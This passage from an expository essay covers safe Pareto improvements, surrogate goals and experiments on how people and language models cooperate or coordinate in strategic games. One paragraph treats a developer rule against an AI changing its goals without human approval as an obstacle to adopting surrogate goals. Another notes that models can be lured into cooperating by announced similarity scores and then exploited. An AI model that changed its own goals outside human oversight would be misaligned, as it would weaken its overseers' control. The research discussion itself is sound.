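A player can safely offer this minimum because it gives the other side no more than it would have got by giving in, so the offer should not reward it for bargaining harder. The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that they can read each other's programs exactly, including what those programs would have done in other circumstances. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reports that the published procedure needs repair because it offers the fallback even to programs that renegotiate more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but he wants to check the mathematics.

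Players may also demand more because they expect conflict to do less harm. Suppose two drivers know that a fallback worth 1 to each will replace any crash. Daring is then never worse than yielding, and it is better if the other driver yields. Drivers who would otherwise have tossed separate coins and averaged 2 may both dare and get 1 each. If the fallback were a shared coin toss, they would both dare and average 2.5, but they would first have to agree on the coin. The fallback is a safe improvement only relative to the policies players actually use with it, and its availability can change those policies.

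DiGiovanni discusses two possible safeguards. The weaker one requires each side to make the same demands whether or not the other takes part in renegotiation. The stricter one requires each side to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. Someone who demands 60% from everybody, but would have demanded 50% had she known that the other would refuse to renegotiate, meets only the weaker requirement. It is not yet clear which requirement is necessary. The weaker one would not prevent the problem in Chicken, where both drivers could dare against everyone because they expected the fallback.

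### Fighting over something less valuable

Another way to make conflict less destructive is to simulate it. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two parties who could replace a war over a territory with a lottery that gives each side the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. Both must honor the result and agree on the probabilities. DiGiovanni points out in an earlier post that such agreement is difficult when each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it.

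Surrogate goals are meant to make threats less harmful. Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named them in 2017. An agent designs a successor that also cares about something new, which the original agent would not mind losing. A threatener can then threaten the new goal instead of the original one. If the successor gives in just as often, and the new threat is slightly easier to carry out, the threatener has a reason to switch, and failed threats then do less harm. The threatener must believe that the successor really cares about the new goal, and the agent may have to adopt it before making any other bargaining commitments.

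In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can verify only afterwards. In one version, the players' representatives play a substitute game, and the players settle the real game according to the result. Deciding whether such an improvement exists can be computationally hard.

All these arrangements become harder to reach once someone has made an unconditional commitment. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that the systems or their developers will make hasty commitments that rule these improvements out. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If the AI could no longer reach a human during a conflict, it would then be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*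 (2026), DiGiovanni describes plans to test whether current models make or recommend such commitments.

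## Experiments with people and language models

DiGiovanni plans to test language models in conflict. Experimenters have already studied simpler games, in which people or models choose separately but may reason in the same way. The best-known experiment with people is the prisoner's dilemma that Hofstadter sent to twenty friends in 1983.

### Hofstadter's friends and readers

Hofstadter expected most of his friends to notice that they were all in the same position and to cooperate. Only six did, and they got $15 each, while the fourteen who defected got $43 each. If all twenty had cooperated, they would each have got $57.

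Even the cooperators disappointed Douglas Hofstadter, because he thought they had the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather buy the Brooklyn Bridge than sell it. Charles Brenner did not want to appear in an international magazine as a defector, and Chris Morgan decided by tossing a coin. Among the defectors, Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating, but gave up because his choice could not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown that cooperative strategies can do well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played only once.

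After seven calls, Hofstadter had five defectors and two cooperators. He considered extrapolating to a final count of about fourteen defectors and six cooperators, which turned out to be exactly right. He justified this kind of extrapolation by saying that people who face the same problem feel much the same pressures. But his argument for cooperating requires people to be more alike than that. Similar pressures may let someone predict what share of a group will cooperate, but any two members may still choose differently.

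The result does not settle whether Hofstadter's argument is sound, because most people in a group can get a problem wrong. The friends also lacked some of the knowledge that the argument assumes. The letter told them they were all about equally bright, but he later wished he had added that everyone should rely on reason alone and that everyone had the same instruction.

In the same column, he announced a contest for his readers, the Luring Lottery. Anyone could send a postcard asking for any number of entries, and the prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. He calculated that if 10,000 people were considering it, each should roll a 6,667-sided die and send in a single entry only if a particular face came up. There would be a 22% chance that nobody entered, but the prize would average nearly $520,000.

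Hofstadter received more than 2,000 replies. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, which would have cut the prize to less than $900 even if nobody had asked for more. But 33 people asked for a million entries and 14 asked for a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol of zeros. Others defined numbers so large that he could not tell whose was largest, and the prize was practically zero.

Selfishness doesn't explain the largest numbers. If the others have sent M entries in total, someone who sends k has a k/(k + M) chance of winning a prize of $1,000,000/(k + M). Her expected winnings are highest when k equals M. A reader who expected 1,133 other entries should therefore have asked for 1,133, which would win her about $221 on average. Asking for a googolplex made sense only for someone who cared about winning the draw and not about the money. We also can't tell from the replies how many readers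 followed Hofstadter's advice, because nearly all who did would have rolled the wrong face and sent no entries, though a few wrote to tell him so.

### "What if everyone did that?"

People often ask this question to criticize somebody's conduct. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether asking it affects what people consider wrong. In the main story, twenty vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use the hook, it does no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will.

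In one version, nobody else is interested in catching more fish. In the other, everyone else would like to use the hook but has decided not to because they are worried about the fish. John's act has the same consequences in both versions, but 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and 44% in the second. In another experiment, all twenty vacationers were interested in the hook, and 51% of participants approved of John using it when widespread use would destroy the fishery, compared with 93% when it would do no damage.

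Levine and colleagues conclude that some people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the act, rather than what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to. This also explains why the woman who plays tennis while her neighbors are at church seems innocent. If they all felt free to play on Sunday mornings, most would still go to church.

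A further experiment tested a plan that would harm others if everyone adopted it but would not defeat itself. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. If everybody used it, the fish would die, but his business would still benefit. Participants judged this plan much as they had judged the hook. John's use of the oil was approved by 71% when the others had no interest in it and by 42% when they did. Participants seemed to care about the harm to everyone who used the lake, not about whether John's plan would defeat itself.

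Most people did not consistently reason this way. When Levine and colleagues asked the same participants about six different levels of interest, 55% always approved of John's act and 18% never did. The remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where enough people were interested to damage the fishery. Children aged four to eleven heard similar stories, such as one about a boy who takes a stone from a path. Of the 180 who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer to each, 26 changed their answer in the expected direction, and 11 in the opposite direction.

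The experiments with adults also excluded many people who failed questions about the story, including half of those in the study with six levels. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a later review, groups this kind of thinking with "we-reasoning", in which people work out what they should do together. But the participants judged a fictional fisherman, and people may do things they think are wrong. Martin Gardner, one of Hofstadter's twenty friends, said that Kant's principle would lead him to cooperate, but he reluctantly defected.

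### Copies that must match or differ

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Gonzalo Ballestero and colleagues, compared the answers of 301 people in the United States and sixteen language models to twelve open questions, such as "name any city in the world" or "name any color". One group of people simply gave an answer. A second group could win a dollar for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third for giving a different one. The models got equivalent instructions without the money. Each model answered every question fifty times under each set of instructions, with no memory of its earlier answers. The table shows how often two answers matched.

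| Who answered | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, across all pairings | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models did respond to the incentives. They answered "1" to the question about numbers only 5.8% of the time when they had no reason to match, but 78.8% of the time when they had an incentive to match. When they had an incentive to differ, they often reasoned that they should choose something obscure. This is sensible for one agent, but copies that reason this way may think of the same obscure answer. Each copy's prediction that the other won't think of it then fails the consistency test.

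When rewarded for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, about as often as when rewarded for matching. Some of the people's advantage probably comes from differences among them, since pairs of models in general agreed only 8% of the time. All sixteen models were available by November 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced most of them.

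Ballestero and colleagues then tested whether the models were unable to randomize. They had each model list a hundred valid answers, or as many as possible, and pick one at random. When both copies did this, they agreed 12% of the time, less than half as often as before. If they had chosen evenly from identical lists of a hundred, they would have agreed only 1% of the time, so they were still favoring some answers. When one copy picked from a list and the other answered as usual, they agreed only 4% of the time. The different instructions made the copies less alike, which reduced agreement further than randomness alone.

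They also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At the highest setting, copies agreed less often under all three sets of instructions, which made them better at differing and worse at matching. The lowest setting had the opposite effects. At both settings, people were still better than the models at differing and worse at matching.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. Agreement rose by about 2 percentage points when matching was rewarded and fell by about 2 when differing was rewarded, although randomizing came up more often in the models' written reasoning. Giving the models the ages, occupations and other characteristics of real participants made them behave more like people, but they still agreed too often when they needed to differ.

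### Agents that know they face a copy

Deborah Sinishaw and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested thirteen models in games that the agents played once, without communicating, and told every agent that the other players were running the same model. They scored the two-player games on a scale where −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 is the payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. They also rotated the option labels so that a habit of picking the first one listed would not look like coordination.

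Copies did well when they needed to match or contribute to a common benefit. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, both small models that anyone can download, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in a public goods game and in the stag hunt, where cooperating together scores highest but cooperating alone is risky. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection would have scored 0, so they cooperated at least part of the time.

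Anti-coordination was the hardest kind of game. Any model could have scored 0 by giving each choice a probability of one half, but Gemma 3 12B and two other small Gemma models scored below −0.5. In a game like the one with two robots and the charging bays, a score of −0.5 means that the copies choose different bays only a quarter of the time, as they would if each had about an 85% chance of choosing the left one. The agents only had to state the probability of each choice, and the researchers calculated the average payoff, so poor randomizing cannot explain the low scores.

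The two commercial models did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination, and Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best possible result in five of the seven kinds of game. But independent copies with nothing to tell them apart can do no better than toss coins in the robots' game, so a score close to 1 means that something told them apart. The researchers addressed the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would have been enough. In their discussion, however, they write that the agents had no player number to break ties with. So the high scores are better evidence that these models can use labels than that they can coordinate without them.

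Results were worse in games between teams of two or three copies. When each agent had three options instead of two, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every game. The two commercial models were left out of the team games because of the cost, so these results come only from models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Every agent also knew that it faced copies, so the scores do not show whether this knowledge helped.

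### When does similarity lead models to cooperate?

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a "similarity score" between 0% and 100% that described how similar the other player was to them. They recorded ten decisions at each score. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose from 0% to 100% |
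|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from never to always, reaching always at a score between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% at a score of 80%, then fell to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Chose at random throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is a similarity equilibrium once each player thinks the other is at least 50% likely to copy her switch. The six models in the first row were therefore slightly more cautious than that theory requires. In their written reasoning, they mostly justified cooperating by their own payoffs and rarely by the total for both players. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason as causal decision theory recommends,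 assuming it could not influence the other player's choice even at a score of 100%.

Neither kind of behavior shows which theory is right. The models were presumably trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and may be repeating whichever argument that training made most likely. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which more capable models tended to be more favorable to evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, future models may cooperate with their copies more often, whether or not the theory is correct.

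Some models responded to similarity scores that they should have ignored. Kundu and colleagues told them that a score came from comparing the two players' answers on a particular test, but for two of the tests the answers were only die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude responded to these scores much as they did to scores based on moral questions or decision problems. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly discounted the random scores, which were no evidence about the other player, but at a score of 100% one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. Three models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

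Anyone who can announce a high score may therefore be able to persuade such a model to cooperate, then defect against it. When the models played each other with similarity scores based on their real answers, the results depended on the choice of test, even though the game and the models stayed the same. With scores based on moral or personality questions, they achieved about 72% of what they could have gained by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. With scores based on expert knowledge questions, where the models often gave different answers, they achieved less than 2%.

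The models also cooperated less in a game with more than two players, and some cooperated less when the researchers described the players' differences instead of their similarities. Kundu and colleagues mention another recent study whose result is closer to what Hofstadter's argument requires. In that study, cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, not on whether both players were the same model.

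Copies can also cooperate without considering that they are alike. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), most of the sixteen models cooperated with copies of themselves about as much as with other models, or more. A model that tends to cooperate would often show this pattern, because its copy has the same tendency and many other models do not.

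### Does a better model help in a crowd?

In crowding games, models choose repeatedly and can see past results. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide in each round whether to use a shared resource, such as electricity, that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%.

Mori and Johnson compare these figures with the results expected from a simple random rule, under which each agent's chance of using the resource is the capacity divided by the number of agents. The rule would cause an overload 26% of the time with three agents and room for one, and 31% with four agents and room for two. But the rule isn't stable, because with Mori and Johnson's payoffs, an agent would do better by using the resource more often. If the agents randomized in equilibrium, they would overload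 the resource 50% of the time in the first case and about 57% in the second. The smaller models therefore did about as well as expected of agents pursuing their own payoffs, while the larger ones did worse. Size may not be the cause, because Mori and Johnson did not keep all other conditions the same across runs.

In another simulation, described in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), twenty copies of GPT-4o moved around a space with a bar in the middle and could exchange messages with their neighbors. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 60%, the level at which the bar became uncomfortable, so the agents nearly solved the problem. In one run, an agent left the crowded bar to make room for others. The copies ran the same model, but each had its own position and memories, which allowed them to act differently.

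*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) asks how much a better model is worth when many competitors use it too. Its agents play the minority game, in which those on the less popular of two sides win. A share f of the agents run a strong model and the rest run a weaker one. Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, each choosing it with probability ½ + ε. A strong agent detects this and chooses the other side with probability q.

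1. On average, each weaker agent adds 2ε to the majority for the favored side, because it chooses that side with probability ½ + ε and the other with probability ½ − ε.
2. Each strong agent subtracts 2q − 1 in the same way.
3. The two groups cancel out when (1 − f) × 2ε = f × (2q − 1).
4. So in a large population, the strong agents' side stops being the less popular one when their share reaches

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

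For example, if ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, the critical share is 25%. Increasing q to 1 lowers it to about 17%, so a more reliable model loses its advantage sooner as others adopt it. Above the critical share, the strong agents could still do better than the weaker ones if some of the strong agents moved to the other side. Chong and colleagues call this sharing. In what they call herding, the strong agents all keep following the same rule, end up in the majority, and do worse than the weaker agents.

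They tested this in a pilot with eleven agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. The agents did not know which models the others were running. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers analyzed the last 50. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. The table shows how many more points per round the strong agents averaged than the weaker ones.

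| Strong agents out of 11 | Measured advantage | Predicted with herding | Predicted with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The strong agents therefore behaved as herding predicts, and when they made up 55% of the group, they did clearly worse than the weak agents. Groups of eleven strong agents averaged −0.40 points per agent a round, compared with −0.26 for groups of eleven weak agents. Eleven agents tossing coins would average about −0.25.

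Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737 from the play of the weaker agents on their own and that of a single strong agent. The formula then gives a critical share of 0.14, close to the 0.13 at which the measured advantage disappeared. The data are too few to make this agreement strong evidence for the formula, since the prediction could have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. The advantage of a single strong agent, 0.11, was smaller than its standard error of 0.13, and the result for six strong agents comes from only two runs.

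The evidence that strong agents win by detecting the others' habits is weaker still. They went against the weaker agents' lean 54% of the time, compared with 60% predicted by the theory and 50% expected by chance. The reversal can happen without any detection. Six agents out of eleven are a majority, so if they all follow the same rule, they will usually lose whichever side the rule favors. Chong and colleagues calculate that six agents sharing a rule unrelated to the others' behavior would have a disadvantage of 0.28, close to the 0.33 they measured.

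In principle, private randomness could turn herding into sharing, but the strong agents would have to use more of it as they became more common. In a large population with the same ε and q, in which 55% of agents are strong, each strong agent would have to replace about 86% of its choices with coin tosses. In the pilot, the researchers gave every agent a private random number in each round. This made the strong agents' choices less alike when there were two or six of them, but not when there were three, and it did not restore their advantage. A lone strong agent lost its small lead. Few agents seem to have used the number to randomize. The obvious rule was to choose side A when the number was below one half, but only 58% of the strong agents' choices fitted it, compared with 50% expected by chance.
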